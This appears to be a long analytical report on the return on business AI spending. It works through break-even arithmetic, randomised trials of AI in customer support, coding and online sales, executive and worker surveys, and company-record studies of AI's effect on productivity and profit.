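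METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately. The median worker reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times. Records of actual work can also overstate the gain. METR (2026) used records of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code to estimate that AI made the tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, but treated this as a rough upper limit on their real gain because people choose which tasks to give to AI.

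A company can better judge whether AI pays by tracking the cost of each piece of work that passes its checks, such as an accepted code change or a resolved customer question, and how much of that work someone later has to redo.

### What a comparison group adds

Even a good measure can't show what would have happened without AI. Suppose a team's output rises by 20% in the year after it gets coding agents. A similar team without them improves by 12% over the same year, because both teams switched to a better testing system. The agents' effect is closer to 8%. If the agents cost $1,500 a month per engineer, each engineer costs $16,000 a month and r = 1, the company needs a 9.4% gain to break even, so it loses a little money on agents that seemed profitable.

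The two teams may differ in other ways. Managers often give new tools to their keenest employees first, and those people might have improved faster anyway. Choosing at random who gets the tool removes this bias, and if the groups are large enough, any chance differences between them should be small. Jellyfish's comparison of heavy and light users can't rule this bias out, because the heavy users chose to use more tokens.

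Shore's *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI* describes a technology chief who measured a rise in productivity to 2.1 times its earlier level in an organisation of 170 people, where the heaviest users each spent $21,000 a month on tokens. An engineer who costs $16,000 a month would have to become 131% more productive to cover that bill, and the organisation's average gain was 110%. The heaviest users may have gained more than average, but the overall figure doesn't measure that, or how much the organisation would have improved without AI.

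Comparison groups are becoming harder to find among software developers. METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025 and found that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expect the biggest gains are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably understates the benefit. A company can partly avoid this problem by giving a tool to some teams a few months before the rest, which serve as a comparison until they get it too.

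### AI inside a product

The break-even formula doesn't suit AI that a company builds into something it sells, because those tokens don't save the staff any time. The company should compare their cost with what customers pay, using the gross margin:

gross margin = (revenue − cost of serving customers) / revenue

If a startup's customers pay it $500,000 a month and it spends $200,000 of that on tokens, its gross margin can be at most 60%. BCG estimates margins of 65% to 80% for software with AI features and 50% to 65% for products built around AI. Ordinary software costs little more to run when customers use it more, but each AI request adds to the bill. At a flat price of $100 a month, a customer who uses $10 of tokens leaves $90 for other costs, while one who uses $130 loses the company $30.

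BCG warns that companies which put these tokens in a general IT budget can't see the margin on each product. Even a healthy gross margin doesn't guarantee a profit, because it leaves out the costs of research, sales and administration. A feature offered at no extra charge lowers the margin but may still pay if it keeps customers from leaving. The company can test this by giving the feature to a random group of customers first and comparing their cancellation rate with that of the other customers.

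## What trials and worker studies found

Researchers have made many comparisons of this kind, giving AI to some workers or customers and not to others. Most find a gain, but hardly any subtract what the AI cost, so the gain counts as a return only if it exceeds the break-even figure.

### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers at a large software company as it introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour than colleagues who had not yet received it, according to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's running review of this research. Less experienced workers gained 30% to 35%, while the most skilled gained very little and the quality of their work sometimes fell. The assistant dates from before ChatGPT, so these figures are best treated as historical.

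If a support worker costs $5,000 a month, a 15% productivity gain is worth $750 a month, far more than an ordinary AI license costs. That assumes there are always more customers waiting for help.

Newer AI systems answer customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Alibaba ran on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. Of 647 customer service workers, 302 supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, while they dealt with the other customers themselves. The other 345 workers answered all customers without the agent.

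Chats became shorter, and the share of customers who came back with the same problem hardly changed. But customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chat the AI agent could take. When the agent reached a technical limit, a worker who took over could maintain quality. When the customer was already angry, workers put less effort into the chats they took over, and stepping in helped less. Across all 680,676 chats, quality barely changed, probably because the agent could take fewer than one in ten and the workers it relieved gave the other customers more attention.

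Faster chats didn't automatically lower Alibaba's wage bill, because Alibaba pays these workers by the chat and also paid them for chats that the AI agent handled under their supervision. Any saving would have to come later, through lower pay per supervised chat or fewer workers. The main results also leave out the cost of the AI agent.

### Programmers with code completion

Cui and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. The trials tested an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next lines of code but couldn't carry out a task by itself. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews before merging. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit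 the data reasonably well, runs from roughly 6% to 46%.

The success rate of builds, which turn code into a working program, fell by 5.5 percentage points. Developers may have been guessing and checking more often. Less experienced developers gained the most, as less experienced workers did in customer support.

The trials didn't subtract the tool's price, but doing so would hardly change the results. For an engineer who costs $16,000 a month, even a 6% gain is worth $960, while a Copilot business seat costs $19 a month.

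### METR's two trials

The best-known contrary result comes from METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For almost all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. The study ran from February to June 2025, and most developers used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

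Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't improve their results by splitting work into smaller pieces, as they could in studies that count pull requests. But the setting limited how much AI could help. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, the developers knew them very well, and only 44% had used Cursor before.

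The sample is also small enough that the choice of statistical method matters. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with a method that accounts for there being only 16 developers, and the interval becomes −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes no effect. Measured by total hours, the slowdown was 24%. The tools probably slowed these developers down, but that isn't certain. METR didn't count the cost of the AI, but if the tools did slow people down, they wouldn't have saved money even if they had been free.

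METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, partly because some developers refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers like those in the trial by early 2026, but it can't tell from the trial by how much. The 2025 slowdown is therefore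 poor evidence about the tools companies are paying for now.

### Coding agents in 2026

Studies of newer tools are much larger but not randomised. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, coding agents that run in a text terminal, in the week of January 5, 2026. They used the records of engineers who never used either tool to estimate how many pull requests the users would have merged without the tools. Over the next 115 days, the users merged 24% more pull requests than this estimate, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

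The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop that could be noise. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found an effect close to zero. The engineers already had AI help in their editors, so the 24% came on top of whatever they gained from that.

All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and they disclose this conflict of interest. One of their comparisons favours the company's product, with a gain of 25% in weeks when an engineer used Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks with Claude Code. They mention that tokens can cost millions of dollars a year but don't subtract that cost from the gains.

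*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports spending at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company set no limit on tokens. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. One stricter method put the average gain after adoption at about 14%, which was borderline statistically significant. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing,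 though heavy users may have been more productive in those months for other reasons.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. That sounds alarming, but the starting point was tiny:

- The average developer created 44.3 pull requests in April 2026. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, the same developer would have created about 30 without it.
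- The 14 extra pull requests cost $856 in tokens, or about $61 each.
- At $16,000 a month, a developer who creates 30 pull requests costs about $530 for each one.

The $61 is also less than half of the $152 per extra change implied by Jellyfish's comparison of heavy and light users.

Spending $856 a month breaks even at a gain of 5.4%. Adding the roughly $1,370 a month of other first-year costs in DORA's example raises the break-even gain to 13.9%. The main estimate of 46% is well above that, but the cautious estimate of 14% is only just above it. The cautious estimate averages in earlier months, when both the gain and the bill were smaller.

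Neither figure includes the strain on code reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated reviewers took over. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but that measure would miss slower damage. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more revenue. He and colleagues found that the extra pull requests were larger and more often added features or fixed bugs, which is evidence against padding, but they couldn't measure what the code was worth.

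The gain also depended on the age of the code. It was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. That fits METR's 2025 result on mature projects.

### Seven experiments at an online retailer

In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured what customers spent, so they did not have to put a price on extra work. Between September 2023 and June 2024, a large international shopping platform tested AI in seven parts of its business, randomly choosing which customers (or, in one case, which products) got the AI version. Prices and everything else stayed the same.

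The table shows the five experiments with detailed sales data. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Use of AI | What the comparison group got | Sample and date | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | A notice that no help was available | 44,614 customers, Sep–Oct 2023 | +16.3% (5% to 28%) |
| Interpreting search queries | Basic translation | 1.85 million customers, May–June 2024 | +2.9% (0.1% to 5.7%) |
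| Writing product descriptions | Human-written text, or none | 4.77 million customers, Dec 2023 | +2.1% (0.4% to 3.7%) |
| Marketing notifications | Standard messages written by staff | 13.7 million customers, one day in Dec 2023 | +1.6% (−5% to 8%) |
| Titles for Google ads | Sellers' own titles | 1.24 million products, Jan 2024 | −4.5% (−12% to 3%) |

The platform's own data team supplied the results for the other two, without any measure of uncertainty. An agent that contested disputed card payments won 15% more often than the previous process, and live translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%.

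The results differ mainly because of what AI replaced. The chatbot replaced nothing, since the platform kept its human staff for problems after a purchase. In another comparison, the chatbot alone did about as well as human staff. When it could pass hard questions to a person, customers spent 11.5% more than those served only by people, although that result is less certain. A company whose sales chat already works well would probably see a gain closer to 11.5% or zero than to 16.3%.

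The same pattern appeared within a single experiment on product descriptions. AI raised sales by 6.5% when the original text had fewer than 50 words, but the researchers found no significant gain for longer text. The ad titles may have failed because nobody had adapted the model to advertising, so it left out words that shoppers search for. In the test of marketing notifications, only about 40% of customers in the AI group received AI-written messages, which would have diluted any effect.

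A small percentage gain can be worth more than a large one if consumers encounter it more often. Fang and colleagues estimated the annual value of each gain from how often a typical consumer encounters that use of AI. The chatbot adds $0.274 per consumer every two months, or $1.64 a year. Search adds only $0.065 in nine days, but because people search often, that comes to $2.63 a year. With $0.54 from descriptions and up to $0.37 from notifications, the total is $5.18 per consumer a year, or $4.63 on more cautious assumptions.

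The total is a rough estimate. It leaves out the ad titles, which may have lost money. It includes one day of notifications multiplied by 365, although the effect on sales that day was indistinguishable from zero. The chatbot figure comes from people who had opened a chat and assumes that a typical consumer does so every two months. The interval for search alone runs from about $0.13 to $5.13 a year.

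Even so, extra sales are better evidence of a return than minutes saved. Most studies of time saved can't measure r, the term in the break-even formula for the share of saved time that becomes useful output. Extra sales don't depend on r, because customers have already decided to pay. The gains came from more customers buying, not from larger orders, and customers returned no more goods than before. For products with AI-written descriptions, returns fell by 3.9%.

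Fang and colleagues measured sales, not profit, and didn't subtract the cost of building or running the AI. If the platform keeps 10% of each extra sale, the chatbot's $0.274 in extra sales per customer is worth 2.7 cents. A chat with 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 3 cents on Claude Opus 5.5, so one chat per customer would lose money. On Haiku 5.5, the same chat would cost less than a tenth of a cent, assuming output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, as they do on Opus. The choice of model could therefore decide whether a sales chatbot is profitable. The results also call for some caution because one of the researchers worked for the platform and two were its consultants.

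A trial of a newer sales agent had similar results. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, an agent built on an open-weight model and trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. The trial covered 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites from May to September. Some saw Javo, some saw an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and most of the rest saw no agent. Javo raised revenue per visitor, after refunds and cancellations, by 10.0% compared with no agent (interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Among visitors who chatted, 21.6% more bought something or became a customer lead with Javo than with GPT-5.2.

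On 20 sites with human sales staff, the share was 11.26% for Javo and 11.20% for people, and Javo cost 1.8% as much per conversation. This comparison is weaker than the one with no agent because it covers only visitors who chose to chat, and those who answer an AI's greeting may differ from those who open a chat with a person. Tannenbaum also works for the company that sells Javo. If another team repeats the result, it would be a strong case for a cheap specialised model over a frontier one.

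### Short tasks and whole jobs

AI does well in experiments on office tasks that take minutes or hours. In a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at BCG, those given GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. On a task chosen because it was beyond the model, those with AI did 19 percentage points worse. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 experiment in which 1,174 adults in Argentina were asked to solve a written business problem, some of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Both more and less educated people did better with AI, which closed about three quarters of the gap between them. Neither study subtracted the cost of the AI from the gains.

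Gains like these have been hard to find in pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful. Where employers provided both a chatbot and training, 93% of workers had used AI at work and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot use had barely changed earnings, hours or wages, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%, according to Imas.

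Some of the saved time may have gone into new work. About 8% of chatbot users reported taking on new tasks, including checking the AI's output. The share was 17% where employers actively promoted AI.

But the Danish records measure what workers earn, and an employer can gain output without raising wages, so the records don't show that AI failed to cover its cost. A gain of a fraction of a percent would cover a typical company's AI bill but be too small to show up in these data. The records end in 2024, before agents were common, and the study doesn't compare the cost of the chatbots with any benefits.

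Otis and colleagues (2023) measured profit directly, which is rare. For five months, they gave some of 640 small business owners in Kenya a free GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. On average, the adviser had no significant effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those that had been struggling did 8% to 10% worse, perhaps because their owners were less able to tell good advice from bad.

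### For which jobs the sums work

The table shows the largest monthly AI bill each gain would cover, assuming that a support worker costs $5,000 a month and a developer $16,000, and that output is worth what the worker costs. For METR's follow-up, 18% less time per task means 22% more output.

| Workers and tool | Gain in output | Bill covered if all saved time is useful | If half is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
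| Support workers, AI assistant | 15% | $750 | $375 |
| Developers, early Copilot | 26% | $4,160 | $2,080 |
| Experienced developers, early 2025 (METR) | negative | none | none |
| The returning developers, late 2025 (METR) | 22%, uncertain | $3,510 | $1,760 |
| Microsoft engineers, coding agents | 24% | $3,840 | $1,920 |
| Mid-sized software company, April 2026 | 46% | $7,360 | $3,680 |

In customer support, almost any AI assistant priced per seat is worth its cost. The return is highest for new staff and poor for the most skilled workers, who gain little. When an AI agent answers customers by itself, the company has to weigh the savings against lower customer ratings.

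For software developers, a $1,500 monthly bill, Uber's limit for one tool, pays for itself on every positive estimate in the table, even if half the saved time is lost. DORA's other first-year costs raise the bill to about $2,870, and at that level only the estimate for the mid-sized company's developers still covers it with half the saved time. The return is doubtful for engineers who maintain old code, because a 12% gain covers at most $1,920 and may not exist.

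The results in the table don't justify spending $10,200 per employee, the typical amount in Ramp's top 1%, if it all goes on tools for staff. That would take a gain of 64%, which only the heaviest users in He and colleagues' study exceeded. Those developers chose how much to use the tools, so a company can't assume that another engineer given the same budget would also triple their output.

Junior developers have some of the largest gains from AI, but they may learn less when they use it, a loss that none of these sums include. Shen and Tamkin (2025) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI help. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, against 67% for the others. The gap was widest in debugging, a skill companies need to fix faulty AI-written code.

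## What executives report about productivity and profit

A trial can show that a support worker or a programmer gets more done with AI, but not whether the company sells or earns more as a result. To learn that, researchers have mostly asked executives. In surveys since late 2025, the share of companies reporting gains from AI ranges from 3% to 96%, largely because the researchers asked different questions.

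### Nearly 6,000 executives, just before the agent boom

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. They used standing panels run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. The American and British panels don't pay their members, and staff check who they are. This guards against impostors, who can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of groups like this.

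The executives estimated how AI had changed their company's sales per employee over the past three years. They could choose a large rise (more than 5%), a small rise, no effect, a small fall or a large fall. To get an average, the researchers counted every small change as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%.

| Country | Fieldwork | Firms using AI | No effect on productivity so far | Average effect so far | Expected over the next three years |
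|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nov 2025 | 78% | 91% | 0.24% to 0.29% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 71% | 89% | 0.24% to 0.29% | 1.9% |
| Germany | Jan 2026 | 65% | 91% | 0.24% to 0.29% | 0.9% |
| Australia | Dec 2025 | 59% | 79% | 0.49% | 0.9% |
| All four | | 69% | 89% | 0.29% | 1.4% |

More than 90% of firms also saw no effect on employee numbers. In the February version of the paper, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that "over 80%" of firms saw no effect on jobs or productivity. The March revision puts both shares at about nine in ten.

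Low adoption doesn't explain the result, since 69% of firms use AI. Even if all of the 11% that noticed an effect were AI users, they would make up only 16% of users. But "using AI" here includes robots and older kinds of machine learning, and only 41% of firms generated text with language models.

The survey's timing is a bigger limitation. The three years under review began around the release of ChatGPT, and for most of that time companies were buying chatbots and code completion. Use of agents began to grow rapidly just as the fieldwork ended. At the mid-sized software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about the tools that pushed companies over their 2026 budgets. The research team plans to repeat the questions twice a year, which should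 eventually fill the gap.

The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity up 1.4%, output up 0.8% and employment down 0.7%. Even so, 60% expected no effect on productivity. Most of the forecast productivity gain comes from the 12% of firms that expected a rise of "more than 5%", so the average depends on the figure assumed for them. Using 10% instead of 7.5% would raise the forecast to about 1.7%.

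Yotzov and colleagues defend the forecasts by showing that their panels predict ordinary sales and employment well. Those sales and employment forecasts do track outcomes, but they are too extreme. In one of the plots, firms that had expected sales growth 10 percentage points higher than others grew only about 5 points faster. Executives also forecast sales every year, but none of them has been through the adoption of AI before.

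### What finance chiefs reported, and what their own figures imply

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed American finance chiefs in almost the same weeks. Between November 11 and December 16, 2025, they collected 603 responses from The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. Another 145 responses came from business associations and Duke alumni by mid-January. The median company had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue.

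The researchers measured AI's effect on productivity in two ways. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker, which gives the reported gain. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted one from the other:

implied gain = AI's effect on revenue − AI's effect on employment

A company where AI raised revenue by 1% and cut staff by 0.5% has an implied gain of 1.5%. The implied figures by company size below come from applying this formula to each group's average answers.

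| | Reported gain, 2025 | Implied gain, 2025 | Reported gain, expected 2026 | Implied gain, expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 1.8% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| 500 or more employees | 2.1% | about 1.1% | 3.1% | about 2.5% |
| Fewer than 500 employees | 1.7% | about 0.6% | 3.0% | about 1.7% |

Large companies expected to cut their headcount by 0.7% in 2026 because of AI, so more than a quarter of their implied gain for that year comes from having fewer people. Smaller companies expected to add a few workers. The implied gain for 2025 was about 0.8% in finance and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Finance and other high-skill services expected a gain of more than 2% in 2026.

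Despite these averages, at least three quarters of companies had an implied gain of zero or less in 2025, and the median company spent only $2,000 on AI that year. This is consistent with the four-country survey, in which nine in ten companies saw no effect.

The surveys agree less about the size of the effect. American executives in the four-country study expected AI to raise productivity by about 2.25% over three years, while the finance chiefs expected 3.0% for 2026 alone. Baslandze and colleagues say the two studies broadly support each other, which is true of the small past effects but harder to accept for the forecasts. Part of the difference may come from the answer scales. The smallest gain finance chiefs could choose was "1 to 5%", which the researchers counted as 3%, so a company with a 1% gain was recorded as having 3%. The gap between reported and implied gains remains when the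 researchers use the bottom or top of each range, but the size of the gain still depends on that choice.

Finance chiefs report productivity gains three times as large as their own revenue figures imply. Baslandze and colleagues think this is because revenue lags behind productivity. Their evidence is that in every sector, the reported gain for 2025 roughly equals the revenue-implied gain expected for 2026. They compare this to computers in the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth did pick up in the 1990s.

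But the same executives forecast the 2026 figure, so the pattern could simply reflect too much optimism. John Graham, a co-author at Duke, told Fortune that there was some delay and that finance chiefs might also just be optimistic. Only actual 2026 revenue can distinguish between the two explanations.

About 85% of the implied gain in labor productivity is total factor productivity, because few companies had bought much equipment for AI. This gain doesn't measure the return on AI spending. More than half of that spending goes on subscriptions, services and training, which neither productivity measure subtracts. A company that earned an extra $100 per worker by spending $120 on subscriptions would count as more productive.

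The median company in the sample sold about $390,000 per employee, so a 0.6% gain is worth roughly $2,300 in extra sales per employee. American firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025, according to Barrero and colleagues. AI would have paid for itself only if the company kept at least 58 cents of each extra dollar of sales after its other costs, which a software company might do but a wholesaler wouldn't. With the 0.29% gain from the four-country survey, the extra sales come to about $1,130, less than the AI cost. A few heavy spenders pull up the average, so many ordinary firms did better than this, and some got a small gain from a $20 subscription.

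### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The most widely repeated figure about AI returns is older and rests on much weaker evidence. *The GenAI Divide* (2025) reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The paper came from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops ways for AI agents to work together. It drew on interviews with 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced projects.

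The report counted a tool as a success only if it was in real use and users or executives credited it with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 5% success rate covered only tools built or bought for a specific task. The report found that 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had reached production, so the failure rate among those that ran a pilot was 75%. The famous 95% failure rate combines the 15% of organisations that ran a pilot without success and the 80% that never ran one. By comparison, about 40% of organisations had put general chatbots into use.

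Even the 5% figure is shaky, because 5% of the 52 organisations in the sample is only two or three. Many of the others may have had gains that nobody measured.

The claim that 95% of organisations got no return from AI spread in August 2025, when investors were already worried about an AI bubble. It was a single round number with a famous university's name attached, and its meaning changed as people repeated it. News stories reported it as the share of AI pilots that failed. Futurism's *C-Suite Dysfunction* later described it as the share of companies adopting AI that had no meaningful growth in revenue. The figure isn't useful for judging how often AI projects pay off.

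### What consultancies find, question by question

Consulting firms survey more companies than NANDA did, and their results look contradictory until they are lined up by question.

EY found that 96% of American companies using AI had productivity gains, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. Deloitte found that 66% of organisations reported productivity benefits, but only 40% said AI was lowering costs and 20% said it was raising revenue, according to TechSpot's *Another report shows most companies aren't making more money from AI*. In PwC's 2026 survey of chief executives, a third reported more revenue from AI over the past year and about a quarter reported lower costs, according to AB magazine. The consultancy Eden McCallum surveyed 300 businesses in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands in late 2025 and found that only one in ten had seen any change in revenue, according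 to *Excitement remains for GenAI, but revenue impact remains minimal* (2026).

| What respondents said | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Our company has had productivity gains from AI | EY, companies using AI | 96% |
| AI has made me more productive | McKinsey | 80% |
| AI brings our company productivity benefits | Deloitte | 66% |
| AI is lowering our costs | Deloitte | 40% |
| AI has a meaningful effect on our operating profit | McKinsey | 37% |
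| AI has raised our revenue | PwC | about 33% |
| AI has lowered our costs | PwC | 26% |
| AI is raising our revenue | Deloitte | 20% |
| AI has changed our sales per employee | Yotzov and colleagues | 11% |
| AI has changed our revenue | Eden McCallum | 10% |
| We got the cost savings we wanted from productivity gains | Gartner | 3% |

The share of executives reporting gains from AI falls as the questions move from perceived productivity to financial results. The surveys also sampled different groups, so small gaps in the table aren't meaningful.

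The McKinsey figures are the most useful because the fieldwork is recent and the same people answered both questions. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), published on August 25, found that nearly nine in ten of 1,719 respondents worldwide said their organisations regularly used AI. The share who saw a meaningful effect on earnings before interest and taxes was 37%, unchanged from a year earlier, Fortune reports. Over the same year, the share of large organisations scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40%. If agents were transforming profits, the 37% should have started to move by the summer of 2026, though agents may still be too new, since many companies began using them heavily only that spring. The survey also found a gain that a study of workers' speed could easily miss. Some 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy some software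 because they could build it themselves.

In October 2026 another wave of headlines said that AI was doing little for companies' finances. Three of the claims behind them came out within about a week, and none comes from a survey of profits. The research firm Gartner presented the 3% figure in the table at a conference for human resources executives in Orlando, according to TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026). The figure counts only organisations that achieved their "desired" savings through productivity, according to Kelly's *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point* (2026). A company that hoped to save 20% and saved 10% would therefore be in the other 97%.

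Only 28% of 500 technical decision-makers surveyed by Komprise, a data management company, worked for organisations that had measured a return on AI, according to Sugue (2026), in *Enterprises report AI maturity but struggle to show ROI*. Organisations that had not measured a return may still have had one. Torsten Slok of Apollo wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). This is an investor's commentary and is best tested against company accounts.

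### Guesswork, optimism and things to sell

To estimate what AI did for productivity, an executive has to imagine the same company without it, which is close to impossible when the effect is small. At a company with revenue of $46 million, a 0.29% gain is about $133,000 a year, and one late order could hide it. "No effect" in these surveys therefore means that no one noticed an effect. An executive who reports a 3% gain is also guessing, probably from how busy or enthusiastic the staff seem.

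Executives may be optimistic about AI because they approved the spending. British firms' forecast gain for the next three years rose from 1.5% to 1.9% between early 2025 and the following winter, though hardly any could point to a gain so far. The advisory firm Teneo surveyed more than 350 chief executives of large listed companies in late 2025. Fewer than half of their AI projects had earned back their cost, yet most of the executives planned to spend more, according to Maruccia in *Most CEOs are ready to spend even more on AI in 2026*. Executives may also be optimistic because a new tool can take more than a year to pay off.

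The firms that run these surveys have a commercial interest in the results. Consultancies sell help with AI, so they benefit from findings that AI works but most companies haven't worked out how to get value from it. Komprise, which sells data management software, put much of the blame in its survey on disorganised data. These interests don't make the numbers false, but they affect which questions the firms ask and which answers they put in the headline.

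In Bain's 2026 survey of 951 respondents, 40% of the companies that tracked their spending saved less than 10%. PitchBook's *40% of executives thought AI could save up to 20%* overstates this result when it reports that AI "didn't deliver", because a saving of 8% is within "up to 20%" and could be many times what the AI cost.

### What staff say

Employees report larger past productivity gains from AI than executives do, but expect smaller future gains. In December 2025, Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 American workers. The workers reported a moderately positive effect on productivity over the past three years, while nine in ten executives reported none. For the next three years, the workers expected a gain of 0.9%, less than half of what American executives expected. They also expected AI to increase employment at their companies by 0.5%, while American executives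 expected it to reduce employment by 1.2%.

Executives and workers each see only part of AI's effect. Executives see the company's sales but may not know how people use AI each day, and those in the survey used it themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Workers see the task but don't know whether anyone paid more for it, and they also misjudge their own speed, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

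In an autumn 2025 survey reported by CFO Brew, Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, found that employees lost more than a third of the time they saved with AI to redoing work. If that figure is right, an engineer who saves the 3.4 hours a week needed to cover a $1,500 monthly bill would keep less than 2.3 of them, and the company would lose money on the tool.

ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, surveyed nearly 14,000 workers in 19 countries and found that regular use of AI rose 13% in 2025 while confidence in its usefulness fell 18%, according to Fortune. Confidence may have fallen partly because workers learned which tasks AI does badly. If so, their later estimates of the time it saves would be more believable than their first ones.

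## What company accounts and records show

Company accounts show sales, profit and staff numbers, which don't depend on anyone's estimate of what AI did. But they rarely show AI spending, because subscriptions and tokens are included in general costs. Economists therefore use other records to work out which companies use AI and how heavily, then check whether those companies' results improved more than others'.

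Babina (2026) argues in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of the available data, that findings can depend on which records researchers use. Datasets differ in whether they capture the invention of AI or its use, skills that a company builds in-house or what it buys from outside, and what companies do or what investors believe. The table applies these distinctions to the records that researchers use most.

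| Record | What it picks up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés and job descriptions | AI specialists on the payroll | Tools bought from vendors |
| Payments to AI vendors | Subscriptions and tokens | In-house work, free tools, and what staff did with the purchase |
| Company filings and calls with investors | What managers choose to mention | AI use that nobody mentions |
| Share prices | What investors expect | What the company does |

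Different measures of AI investment can rank the same companies differently. Suppose an insurer employs 40 machine learning engineers who build its fraud detector, while a software company with no AI specialists spends $3 million a year on coding agents. The insurer would look like the bigger AI investor in hiring data, but the software company would in payment data. A third company might raise its share price by announcing an AI strategy while doing very little. Even simple counts of users differ, as the Census Bureau's and Ramp's adoption rates do.

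### Companies that hired AI specialists

The best evidence of a gain in American companies' accounts comes from hiring. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) measure a company's AI investment by the share of its staff with AI skills, from older machine learning to generative AI and agents. Their data cover 15 years of listed American companies, and their main result covers 2018 to 2024.

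At companies where the share of AI staff grew faster by one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ), sales per worker grew by an extra 6.2 percentage points over the six years, or about one point a year. Total factor productivity grew by an extra 7.5 points. Both figures come from Long (2026) in *Fact of the Week*, a post for the technology policy think tank ITIF.

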